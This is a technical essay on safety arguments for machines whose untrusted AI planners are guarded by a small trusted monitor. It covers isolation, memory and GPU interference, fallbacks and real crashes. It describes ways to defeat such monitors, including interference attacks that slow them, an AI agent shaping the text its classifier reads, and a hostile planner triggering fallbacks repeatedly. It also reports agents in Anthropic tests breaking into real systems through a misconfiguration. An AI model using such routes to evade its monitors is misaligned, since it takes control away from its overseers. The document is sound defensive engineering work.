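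Verifying the drivers is more feasible if they are small. Heiser's group has written a network driver of 400 lines, compared with 3,000 for the Linux version, and has shown that automatic tools can verify a driver of this kind. Multicore kernels are harder to verify. Heiser describes the verification of multicore seL4 as still in progress, so a safety case can't yet cite the proofs for a kernel that runs on all the cores of a modern chip.

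The proofs also establish little about timing, so the kernel's worst-case running time needs a separate analysis. Heiser's group published one for older 32-bit Arm chips, but it fell out of date when its main tool lost its maintainers and Arm stopped publishing instruction timings. The group has recently revived the analysis for 64-bit RISC-V, where it can work out those timings from the chip's design files.

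A newer version of seL4 gives each program a budget of processor time, the kind of trusted scheduling mixed-trust computing needs. Heiser expects its functional proof in mid-2027 and a formal framework for checking schedules in September 2027. Until then, claims about its timing depend largely on measurement. Even a proven processor-time budget wouldn't limit how heavily a program on another core uses memory.

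### Cores that compete for memory

Memory chips divide their storage into banks, each with many rows. Different banks can work in parallel, but a single bank has to close one row before it opens another. On most of the boards that Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, tested, this takes about 60 nanoseconds. If every request needs a new row in the same bank, the memory delivers only 64 bytes in that time:

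64 bytes / 60 nanoseconds ≈ 1.07 gigabytes a second.

Nvidia's Jetson Orin AGX has a peak memory bandwidth of 204.8 gigabytes a second, but in the worst case it delivers about half a percent of that.

Suppose a monitor sends eight requests at once, one to each of eight banks, and cannot continue until all eight finish. Without interference, this takes one unit of time. If another program also sends one request to each bank, the monitor waits at most one extra unit. If the other program instead sends all eight of its requests to the same bank, the monitor's request there may wait eight units, which delays the monitor even though its other seven requests have finished.

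Sullivan and colleagues tested this on two Raspberry Pi models, an Intel desktop and the Jetson. A victim program on one core read through an array twice the size of the shared cache, first alone and then with attacking programs on three other cores. On the Raspberry Pi 5, attackers that wrote to a single bank made the victim 88 times slower, although together they wrote less than 440 megabytes a second. Attackers that read from all the banks used the most bandwidth and slowed the victim the least.

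Suppose the delivery robot's monitor normally takes 2 milliseconds to check a reading. If it ran 88 times slower, it would take 176 milliseconds, and the robot would travel another 35 centimetres before braking. The robot has 10 centimetres to spare, so the monitor could run at most 26 times slower. The victim program did little except read memory, so a monitor that calculates more and reads less would probably slow down less.

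Programs on different cores can still slow each other down when the shared cache is partitioned. *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (2024) describes attacks that flooded one bank of a shared cache and made a victim up to ten times slower, even though the victim had its own core and cache partition. In *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (2025), some ways of partitioning the cache on an Nvidia Orin chip slowed a victim more than no partitioning did. Even a core's private cache may be exposed. On the Raspberry Pi 4, anything in a private cache must also be in the shared one, so a core that pushes data out of the shared cache can also remove it from another core's private cache. *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* (Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues, 2026) identified this path by modelling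 the chip.

A more direct protection is to limit how much memory traffic each core can generate. Existing regulators limit the total without regard to banks, so a safe limit has to be low enough for the case where all the traffic goes to one bank. A limit that low leaves most of the memory's bandwidth unused. Sullivan and colleagues designed a regulator with a separate limit for each bank. In simulation, it kept the victim's running time within 13% of normal, and ordinary programs on the other cores ran 5.74 times faster on average than under a single overall limit. A manufacturer would need a chip with the regulator built in.

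### What aviation guidance requires

*AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) is guidance on this problem from EASA, the European aviation regulator. It defines an interference channel as anything on the chip that could let programs interfere with each other. The applicant has to find the channels that could affect the software and verify the protection chosen for each. The American regulator, the FAA, issued its counterpart, *Use of Multi-Core Processors*, in January 2024.

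If the chip has "robust partitioning", which separates programs in both resources and time across all the cores, the applicant can test each program and measure its worst-case running time separately. Otherwise, any program still exposed to interference needs testing on the real chip, in its final configuration, with all the other software running. EASA considers simulation less likely to reveal errors because it may not reproduce the chip's proprietary internal mechanisms.

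Robust partitioning greatly reduces the work needed for an update, because the evidence about the monitor's timing stays valid when the planner changes. Without it, the manufacturer probably has to repeat the timing tests each time. Applicants can skip the interference analysis if nothing on the chip is above level C and the safety analysis doesn't require robust partitioning. Fenn and colleagues describe a level A monitor with a level C function, which doesn't qualify for this exemption if both run on the same chip.

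EASA also suggests a "safety net" outside the multicore processor to detect and handle failures within it. The external malfunction unit at a traffic light has the same role.

### Graphics processors

A planner's neural network often runs on a graphics processor (GPU). On many robot computers the GPU shares memory with the other processor cores, so it can delay a monitor that never uses the GPU. *Ripple* (2026) reports measurements on Nvidia's GB10 chip, where an average memory read took 126.1 nanoseconds alone and 283.7 while the GPU was streaming data. Each read had to wait for the one before, so a monitor that makes 100,000 such reads would need about 28 milliseconds instead of 13. The chip's software offered no effective way to prevent this, since changing priorities on the processor cores didn't change the GPU's share of the memory.

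Interference is often much milder. When three ordinary tasks ran together on the GB10's processor cores, their 99th-percentile run times were only 2 to 7% longer than when each task ran alone. But the exclusion argument has to cover the worst interference the planner could cause, so testing only such workloads is not enough to show that isolation holds.

If the monitor uses a neural network of its own, it may have to share the GPU as well. *PairSight* (2026) gives an approximate formula for how long an operation takes on a shared GPU:

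*T* ≈ *T*_compute + *N*_miss × (*L*_base + *Q*_shared).

*T*_compute is the time spent calculating, *N*_miss is the number of reads and writes that go to the shared cache or memory, *L*_base is the normal time for each read or write, and *Q*_shared is the extra wait caused by other programs. Reserving some of the GPU's computing units for the monitor protects *T*_compute but not *Q*_shared, because the monitor still shares memory with other programs.

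Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, compared Nvidia's isolation features. They ran one neural network at its highest reliable rate, gradually increased the load from a second, and counted how often the first missed its deadline. The strongest feature, MIG, divides both the computing units and the memory. On a data-centre GPU, MIG kept missed deadlines close to zero for a medium-sized network, but some occurred with the largest networks at high rates. The Jetson boards in the study, the kind that suits a robot, don't have MIG but do have Green Contexts, which divide only the computing units.

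The aviation guidance is unclear about GPUs that share memory with the monitor's core. EASA exempts GPUs that work under another core's control, but lists them in a category of cores that share no memory or cache, so a GPU that shares memory with the monitor's core probably shouldn't be exempt. The simplest approach is to keep the monitor off the GPU and limit the GPU's memory traffic, if the chip allows it.

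### Power and heat

Green Contexts worked less well on the small Jetson Orin Nano than Martín and colleagues had expected. Each network had its own half of the GPU's computing units, yet deadlines were missed at every network size. The cause appeared to be electrical power. With both networks running, the board approached its 20-watt limit, and the GPU's clock suddenly dropped to about half its maximum frequency. Missed deadlines almost disappeared when the researchers repeated the test on the larger Orin AGX, which can draw up to 50 watts, with the same number of computing units for each network and the clock fixed at the Nano's maximum.

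Two programs with separate computing units can still slow each other down through the power supply. They can also do so through heat, because a chip that gets too hot has to slow down or switch off. A planner that keeps the GPU busy on a summer afternoon could delay a monitor that passed all its tests in a cool laboratory.

The main protection is to fix the clock at a speed that the board can sustain under full load at the highest permitted temperature. EASA asks applicants to document clock frequencies and any energy-saving features that can change them. The designer also has to measure the clock, because a setting may have no effect. On the GB10, the software accepted a limit on the processor's clock but didn't apply it. A fixed clock won't prevent overheating if a fan fails, so the monitor also needs a temperature limit at which the machine stops, set low enough that it is still able to.

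### When memory or settings change

A software proof assumes that memory keeps the values written to it. In late 2025 this assumption became a practical problem for airlines. An Airbus A320 flown by JetBlue from Cancun to Newark pitched down without a command. In an emergency directive quoted in AVweb's *EASA Issues Emergency Directive On A320 Aircraft*, the European regulator named a malfunction of the elevator aileron computer as a possible contributing factor and called the rest of the flight uneventful. FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding* reports that, according to US investigators, 22 people were injured and the aircraft lost 100 feet.

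Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". A regional working paper from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, calls this a single event upset, in which radiation changes a stored value. The recall affected around 6,000 aircraft, and ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* reports that airlines had to install a serviceable computer before the first flight on 30 November or ground the aircraft.

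The aircraft was running the newest software for that computer, and Airbus found that reverting to the previous version removed the risk, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes*. This suggests that the computer's resistance to radiation depended partly on its software, so an update could weaken it.

Untrusted software isn't the cause in any of these accounts. But radiation could also change a page table and give Linux access to the monitor's memory. seL4's developers state that their proofs don't apply if a cosmic ray changes memory. Error-correcting memory repairs most single-bit errors. Some chips also run two cores in lockstep, meaning both execute the same instructions and the hardware compares the results. Lockstep doesn't catch an error that affects both cores in the same way.

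Wrong settings can defeat isolation without any hardware fault. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic described security tests in which AI agents broke into real systems. The agents had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfigured setting, which apparently nobody had checked, had connected them to the internet.

### Tests for a particular design

A manufacturer can test each path on the finished machine, with the final software and settings. The tests should try to break the isolation, since normal operation may never use a given path.

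| Path | Test | Isolation has failed if |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged code | From inside the Linux kernel, try to write to the monitor's memory, its page tables and the registers that control them | Any write succeeds |
| DMA | Order each device to write to the monitor's memory, including during start-up | Any write succeeds |
| Control of the machine | Crash Linux, then make it request a reset, a power-off and a slower clock | The monitor or its fallback action stops working |
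| Cores and GPU | Run programs designed to overload each cache, memory bank and connection, separately and together | The monitor exceeds its time limit |
| Power and heat | Repeat the timing tests at the highest permitted temperature and lowest supply voltage | The clock drops or the monitor exceeds its time limit |
| Changed memory | Flip bits in the monitor's data and in the page tables | The machine carries on with a wrong value |
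| Settings | At every start, read the settings back from the hardware and try the forbidden connections | A setting differs or a connection works |

The first two tests can give fairly conclusive answers, because the hardware either blocks a write or allows it. The timing tests are harder to interpret, because a program that overloads the memory in one way may miss another way that does more harm. On the Raspberry Pi 5, the attack with the highest bandwidth was the least harmful of the four that Sullivan and colleagues tried. The method that Khelassi and colleagues use is a better starting point than choosing an attack by its bandwidth. Engineers model the chip, list the combinations of memory requests that could interfere, and run a small test program for each. If the measurements don't match the model, they correct it and look for interference paths they missed.

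If the monitor's timing was tested only beside the current planner, the manufacturer has to repeat the test each time it retrains the planner. It can keep the timing evidence if the monitor met its time limit beside test programs that push every shared part to its known worst case, provided that the hardware, the settings and the monitor stay the same.

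## Do the base's rule and its fallback action prevent harm?

A machine can hurt someone even if its trusted base passes every isolation test, because isolation only lets the base carry out its rule and fallback action as designed. The safety case also assumes that obeying the rule prevents the harm, and that the fallback action is safe whenever the base uses it.

Even if the delivery robot's monitor is perfectly isolated and free of errors, its rule may not cover a hazard, or its fallback action may cause harm. If the rule is to brake for every obstacle, the robot can still drive off the edge of a loading dock, because the edge isn't an obstacle. If the monitor correctly brakes for a parked bicycle while the robot is on an icy ramp, the robot can slide backwards into somebody's legs.

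### Rules that depend on outside judgements

The robot's braking rule needs only a distance, which the base measures itself. Other rules need information that is harder to get. Fenn and colleagues discuss a scheme for road vehicles in which a learned component estimates a quantity, such as the friction between tyres and road, and the uncertainty of that estimate. If the uncertainty is too high, conventional software replaces the estimate with a worst-case value.

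A car's braking distance is *v*²/2*μg*, where *v* is its speed, *μ* is the friction coefficient and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 20 metres a second, the car needs about 25 metres if *μ* is 0.8 and 68 metres if it is 0.3. Suppose the road is icy and *μ* is 0.3, but the learned component reports 0.8 with low uncertainty. The conventional software keeps the estimate because the reported uncertainty is low. The monitor then calculates the braking distance correctly from the wrong value of *μ*, and brakes more than 40 metres too late.

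Fenn and colleagues point out that the scheme works only if the uncertainty estimates can be trusted, which is doubtful for a network that makes confident mistakes. In one variation, the permitted uncertainty depends on the risk in the current situation. But assessing the situation generally requires perception too, so the argument becomes circular.

A proof about the rule doesn't remove this dependence. In another scheme that Fenn and colleagues examine, a neural network draws boxes around objects in an image, and conventional software enlarges the boxes. A theorem guarantees that an enlarged box contains the whole object if the original box overlapped it. The guarantee doesn't cover a cyclist the network misses, because there is no box to enlarge.

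An engineer can find such dependencies by asking, for each input to the rule, what would happen if it had the worst possible value. If a false friction estimate can lead to a crash, whatever produces the estimate belongs in the trusted base. The designer can remove the learned component by always assuming a friction coefficient of 0.3, but the car then has to keep 68 metres clear at 20 metres a second, even on a dry road. Jackson and colleagues would call this monitor sensitive but not very tolerant.

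Adding a monitor that checks whether the network is in familiar conditions may only move the problem to the monitor. Fenn and colleagues note that many such monitors are themselves learned.

### A trusted base for AI agents

The same problem arises in software that doesn't control physical machines. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes a control layer for AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose actions such as changing files or sending emails. The layer runs on top of Linux or Windows and treats the model's outputs as proposals. The paper presents a design and suggests tests, but reports no results from a working system.

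The trusted base includes the policy engine that approves or denies actions, the code that checks permissions, the layer every action must pass through, and the audit log. Language models, summarisers and classifiers are outside it. Enforcement must be deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same decision.

Suppose a company forbids its agents to email confidential documents to outsiders. Someone or something must decide which documents are confidential. Sharma and Shah acknowledge that some policies, including those that depend on what data means, may rely on probabilistic classifiers outside the base. For these policies, enforcement is guaranteed to be deterministic, but classification is not.

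If the classifier mislabels a confidential merger plan as public, the policy engine approves the email containing it and logs the reason. The design's main invariant, that no action with side effects happens without an approval, still holds. If the classifier misses 2% of confidential documents and agents try to send 1,000 of them, about 20 will get out. Replaying the decision from the log won't reveal the error, because the log contains the wrong label and the policy engine will reach the same decision.

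The design denies an action when it is unclear how the policy applies, such as when a classifier has low confidence. This helps with doubtful cases but not when the classifier is confident and wrong. The untrusted agent may also have written the text that the classifier reads, which would let it influence the judgement meant to restrain it.

The company could use a rule that doesn't require interpreting the text, so that the safety argument no longer depends on the classifier. For example, the base could label everything in the legal department's folder as confidential and stop any agent that has opened a file there from emailing outsiders. This would block some harmless emails, and it would protect a merger plan only if people saved it in that folder.

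Sharma and Shah also point out that permitted actions can add up to harm. If an agent may send a supplier 50 customer records a day, it can send 10,000 in 200 days. The base can prevent this with a counter. A fixed rule that recognises an agent gradually weakening a system's security settings is harder to write, and Sharma and Shah expect that detecting such patterns may again require probabilistic methods outside the base.

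The fallback action in this design is to deny the request, including when the policy engine or the audit log stops working. Denying a request to send an email is usually safe. But suppose an agent is moving a hospital's alarm service to a new server. If the policy engine fails after the agent switches off the old service, the base denies the request to start the new one, and the hospital has no alarms. Denying a step is safe only if the system can safely stay as it is, so here the base should not let the agent switch off the old service until the new one is running.

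### One action for every state

A moving machine has the same problem and less time to solve it. In mixed-trust computing, the default action *α*ᴛ must be safe from every enforceable state (*C*φ), but the right action may be to brake in one state and accelerate in another.

In a simulation by de Niz and colleagues, a drone hovered when its mission software stopped sending commands. Suppose a similar drone is 60 metres up with 90 seconds of charge left when its mission software crashes, and the base makes it hover. The drone stays inside its virtual fence, as the rule requires, but falls when the battery runs out.

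If the drone descends at 2 metres a second, it needs 30 seconds to land. With a reserve of 15 seconds, it can hover for at most

90 − 30 − 15 = 45 seconds

before it has to start its descent. If it had less than 45 seconds of charge when the software crashed, hovering would be the wrong action from the start. A safety proof that leaves the battery out of the drone's state is really about a drone with unlimited charge.

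The designer can fix this by having the base land the drone when the charge gets low. The base then needs a battery gauge that is reliable in cold weather, a height measurement, and landing code. The safety case also needs a claim about what is underneath the drone.

Stopping on a railway crossing is harder to fix. Suppose a car 4.5 metres long approaches a crossing 10 metres wide at 8 metres a second. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, it travels 1.6 metres before braking and 4 metres while braking, so it needs 5.6 metres to stop. If the base orders the brakes on when the front of the car is less than 5.6 metres from the crossing, the car stops on the tracks. Only once the front is 8.9 metres past the near edge can the car brake and stop with its rear beyond the far edge. The car takes 1.8 seconds to drive through this dangerous 14.5-metre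 stretch.

Within that stretch, the safer fallback is usually to keep going and stop on the other side. The front of the car would then come to rest 10.1 metres beyond the crossing, so that much road has to be clear. The base should check this before the car is committed, 5.6 metres from the near edge, which requires a longer-range sensor that can detect obstacles up to 25.7 metres ahead. Where the base once needed only a brake command, it now also needs a map and the car's position to locate the crossing, and control of the steering to get the car over it if the planner has crashed.

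Even then, someone may step onto the far side after the car has committed to crossing, during the 2.5 seconds it needs to clear the tracks. Stopping and continuing are then both dangerous. The developers have to either rule out this situation, for example by keeping pedestrians away from the exit, or accept the remaining risk in the safety case.

### When the fallback keeps happening

A faulty planner can trigger a fallback repeatedly, though designers tend to analyse it as a single event. Suppose the drone is 600 metres from home, flies at 10 metres a second and has 90 seconds of charge left. The flight should take 60 seconds. If the mission software misses every other command, the drone hovers half the time and needs about 120 seconds. It runs out of charge roughly 150 metres from home, even though it never left its fence and no single hover did any harm.

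On a road, the danger may come from other people's reactions. A car that brakes briefly every few seconds may never hit anything, but a driver behind could eventually run into it. A hostile planner could deliberately cause this braking without getting an unsafe command past the monitor.

The base can count its interventions and take over permanently after, say, three in ten seconds. The counter has to be inside the base, and restarting the planner must not reset it. Sharma and Shah include a similar mechanism for AI agents, in which repeated denials can lead to restriction or quarantine. But a permanent takeover lets the planner determine where the machine stops, because it can trigger the takeover by misbehaving there. The final action therefore has to be safe everywhere the planner can take the machine.

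How often the fallback runs also affects how good it has to be. Fenn and colleagues note that a backup with reduced capability may be acceptable, depending on how often the main function fails. For example, a "limp home" mode that is acceptable if used once a year could be dangerous if used on every trip.

### Uber, 2018: a guard that was switched off

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own experimental driving system, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, gives this sequence:

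| Seconds before impact | Speed (miles an hour) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 45 | The classification changes between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and each change discards her earlier movements |
| 1.5 | 44 | The system finds an object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | The system predicts a collision that it can no longer steer around, and suppresses braking for one second |
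| 0.2 | 41 | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the system plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. The operator was supposed to take over during the delay, but nothing alerted her that it had begun. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The fallback therefore depended on the operator paying attention, which Uber rarely checked.

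The emergency rule was also too weak. After the delay, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision altogether, not if it would just make it less severe. The system also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact under that limit, it would still have hit the woman at about 35 miles an hour, according to a rough calculation from the recorded speeds. Under the limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 miles an hour.

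The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and because the brake module could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. After the crash, engineers solved both problems by changing the frequency of Uber's radars and assigning priority according to the circumstances.

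Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's movements. The system avoided the collision in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. This is encouraging evidence for a simple, independent guard, but the simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The system's pedestrian function was also designed for speeds up to 43 miles an hour, about the speed of the car in the last two seconds.

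The crash shows that adding an untrusted controller can mean disconnecting a guard that was already there. Because the guard was off, the crash doesn't show whether an active, isolated guard would have been sufficient. To find out, engineers could drive the same model of car at a moving dummy at night, with both sets of radar switched on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the one-second delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 miles an hour, so this is weak evidence about false alarms at 45.

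### Cruise, 2023: a fallback that caused injury

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi was crossing a junction in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. A woman crossing the road ahead against the signal walked through the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the taxi, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet.

The taxi's rule failed before its fallback did. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned. While the woman was in its lane, the taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour, because a learned component predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. The prediction was right, but accelerating left the taxi less time to react to a surprise. The engineering analysis in Cruise's published report (2024) adds that the software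 checked whether the woman or the Nissan would cross the taxi's path, but not whether they would collide with each other.

She fell into the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. According to the same analysis, this was the last moment at which braking could have avoided contact. The taxi began to brake about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 miles an hour. It then stopped, but started moving again a twentieth of a second later.

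According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software either stayed where it was after a collision or pulled over out of traffic, depending on factors such as where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It mistook this impact for a collision with the side of the taxi, so it pulled over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the engineers also found that the software didn't detect where the woman was and was wrong about the taxi's own position.

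The taxi could have dragged her as far as 100 feet, but it stopped sooner because her body resisted its movement and the software detected a slipping wheel. The software did not detect that a person was trapped. Remote operators connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman reports that the engineers identified no hardware or software failure, so the crash is a good example of the accidents Leveson describes, in which nothing fails.

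The industry calls the result of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objects that the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if the remaining risk isn't minimal. He thinks the taxi should have waited briefly for remote assistance, and that no vehicle should move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath it.

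A simple base with an impact sensor and control of the motor could keep the car stationary after a collision until a person released it. No learned component would have to work out what the car had hit. But Cruise had reasons for wanting its taxis to move. Stranded ones had blocked streets and emergency crews, and Koopman suspects that criticism of this influenced the design. The crash shows that pulling over can be disastrous, but staying put isn't always safe either, because a car that did so after every minor bump could be left on a railway crossing.

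Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and stated that the updated version would have stayed stationary in this crash. Further evidence from its own taxis is unlikely, because Cruise had ceased operations by the time the US road safety regulator closed its investigation (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025). The regulator had examined 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, of which five were collisions. Five collisions would be far too few to test a choice between fallbacks, even if the software had faced that choice in all five. Engineers would need to stage many kinds of collision with dummies, including dummies under the car, and check which fallback the software chose each time.

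### The 737 MAX: authority based on one sensor

On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic safety function called MCAS acted on a false measurement. MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air appeared too high. It used one sensor at a time to measure that angle.

In October 2018 and March 2019, two of these aircraft crashed and 346 people died. In each case, a faulty sensor reported a much higher angle than the real one soon after take-off, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots moved the stabiliser back, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

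MCAS followed its design, so a proof that its code met the specification wouldn't have helped. Better isolation wouldn't have helped either, because no other software had interfered with it. Bloomfield and Rushby class the MCAS accidents among those caused by interactions between components, which a fault in one component can trigger. Here the fault was in a sensor, and MCAS, as designed, responded by repeatedly moving a powerful control surface.

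The MCAS crashes show a danger in giving a trusted base priority in controlling the hardware. If a monitor can override all other commands, its false alarms have to be survivable, including one that keeps repeating. The crashes don't show that trusted bases fail to guard against untrusted planners, because MCAS wasn't a trusted base with that role.

Boeing's revised MCAS compares two sensors and doesn't act if they disagree. It acts only once for each high-angle event, and the pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the control column. Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one, so this solution works only if the aircraft is safe to fly without MCAS. Many machines can't switch off their safety function so easily. For any function with this much authority, the most useful test is to feed it the worst false reading in each phase of flight and see whether ordinary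 crews who haven't been warned keep control.

### The F-16: a fallback that works

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is the best evidence that a rule and a fallback can prevent a specific harm. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, the software takes over and pulls it up. The pilot plays the role of the planner in an autonomous machine, and the argument doesn't depend on the pilot being conscious.

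Published counts of saves differ. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with 12 saves involving 13 pilots, the highest published figure. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Neither count is dated, but the laboratory's is probably older.

A typical save begins when tight turns drain the blood from a pilot's brain. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee from an allied country who lost consciousness this way and survived because Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up. The aviation website Fighter Sweep describes a save in which the system took over from a student pilot at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. Less than 30 seconds passed between the loss of control and full recovery. Popular Science describes two more pilots who passed out over Nevada about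 six months apart. In one case, the system engaged at about 2,600 feet.

Each of these cases is convincing, because an unconscious pilot in a diving aircraft has almost no other way to survive. The hazard was also common. According to DefenceTalk, US Air Force F-16s had 34 accidents between 1992 and 2004 in which a controllable aircraft flew into the ground, killing 24 people. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to such accidents and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of them. If both figures are right, the system could prevent almost three-quarters of all F-16 deaths.

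Both assumptions are unusually easy to satisfy here. The ground doesn't move, so the rule can use a stored terrain map and doesn't need a learned component to recognise anything. The fallback is to climb into air that is normally empty, whereas a car has no direction that is as reliably safe.

The designers also tried to avoid false alarms. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for US fighter units, says the system is required to activate only when necessary. Otherwise, it would take control from a pilot who is flying low on purpose. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override the system, so its protection isn't absolute. A strict exclusion argument would not allow an override, since a confused pilot could use it to stop a correct recovery.

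The saves don't show that the aircraft is safe in other respects. For example, the US Air Force developed a separate system to prevent collisions with other aircraft. A count of saves also isn't a success rate. For readers to calculate that rate, the Air Force would have to publish how many F-16s hit the ground with the system working. For them to judge the system's tolerance, it would have to publish how often the system pulled up without good reason. A comparison with the earlier accidents would also require the hours flown on similar missions in each period.

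### Evidence that would settle the question

The manufacturer of an autonomous machine can test the rule on recorded accidents, including those that involved human drivers. Engineers work out what the monitor would have done in each accident and look for cases where the machine would have obeyed the rule and somebody would still have been hurt. One such case refutes the claim that the rule is enough to prevent harm from that hazard. If they find none, the claim has support, but only for the kinds of accident in the records.

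The fallback needs a different test because its safety depends on when it starts. Engineers can simulate it from every point in a recorded journey at which the base might use it. At ten decisions a second, a half-hour drive has 18,000 starting points, and a few of them will probably be on crossings, in tunnels or in front of an ambulance. Each simulation has to continue until the machine is somewhere it can safely stay, and has to include the people who might react to the machine. Engineers should then repeat the worst cases on a real machine with worn brakes or a low battery.

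Testing with random planner failures reveals little about the effects of triggering the fallback repeatedly, because the worst pattern may be rare. A search program can instead control the planner and look for the sequence of missed and rejected commands that does the most harm while the monitor works correctly. If it finds one that drains a drone's battery or strands a car on railway tracks, the designer has to change the rule or the fallback, because a faulty planner could produce the same sequence.

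Once the machine is in service, the manufacturer should record every intervention by the monitor, whether it was necessary, and what happened to everyone nearby over the next few minutes. It should also record any harm that occurred when the monitor did nothing, because otherwise nobody can tell a monitor that prevents every accident from one that misses most of them.

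## What failure rate can the argument support?

Even a good trusted base sometimes fails, so the accident rate depends partly on how often it has to stop the untrusted parts, as with the AI controller that caused extra emergencies at a plant.

### Planner errors as demands on the monitor

Engineers call each occasion on which a protection system has to act a demand. If demands arrive at a rate *d*, and *pfd* is the system's probability of failure on demand, then

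accident rate = *d* × *pfd*.

Suppose the delivery robot's planner heads for a stationary person once in 200 hours, and the monitor misses one such demand in 10,000. One robot then hits somebody about once in 2 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, has about one collision a year. If a retrained planner makes the same mistake once in 10 hours, the fleet has about 20 collisions a year.

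The new planner can also change the *pfd*. The figure of one in 10,000 is an average over a mix of situations, and the new planner may make more of its mistakes at dusk, when the monitor's sensor might work less well. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) accepts test results as evidence for a *pfd* only if situations occur in the tests with the same probabilities as in real operation. So the manufacturer may have to measure both numbers again after an update.

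The demand rate is fairly easy to measure. If a demand occurs once every 200 hours, a 20,000-hour trial produces about 100, and the monitor should stop nearly all of them from hurting anyone. Showing that the *pfd* is small is much harder.

### Why two failure rates don't simply multiply

A manufacturer might try to lower the *pfd* by adding a second monitor. If each monitor misses one demand in 1,000, multiplying the two figures gives a combined *pfd* of one in a million. The calculation is valid only if the monitors fail independently, and they probably don't, because some situations are hard for both.

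Suppose 1% of demands are hard. Each monitor misses 10% of the hard demands and none of the others, so each misses one demand in 1,000 overall. Even if their failures on hard demands are unrelated, both miss 10% × 10% of that 1%, which is one demand in 10,000. The multiplication was wrong by a factor of 100. The general formula for two channels, A and B, is

*pfd*ᴀ × *pfd*ʙ + Cov(*θ*ᴀ, *θ*ʙ),

where *θ* is the probability that a channel fails in a given situation, and the covariance is positive if the two channels tend to find the same situations hard. Littlewood and Rushby note that engineers typically don't know the covariance and can't easily estimate it.

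The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing their work with each other. The programs had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more inputs. Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs for an input differed from those of a trusted reference program.

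The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed together. Programs from both universities shared faults. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case.

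Supporters of multi-version programming, mainly the computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis and his former students, objected that the experiment's student programmers had worked too casually and that 200 tests were too few. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the programmers had already done their own testing before those 200 tests. They also found no evidence that the critics' own experiments had tested independence. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, did test independence and also rejected it. This answers the complaint about method well, although all these experiments used students and fairly small programs.

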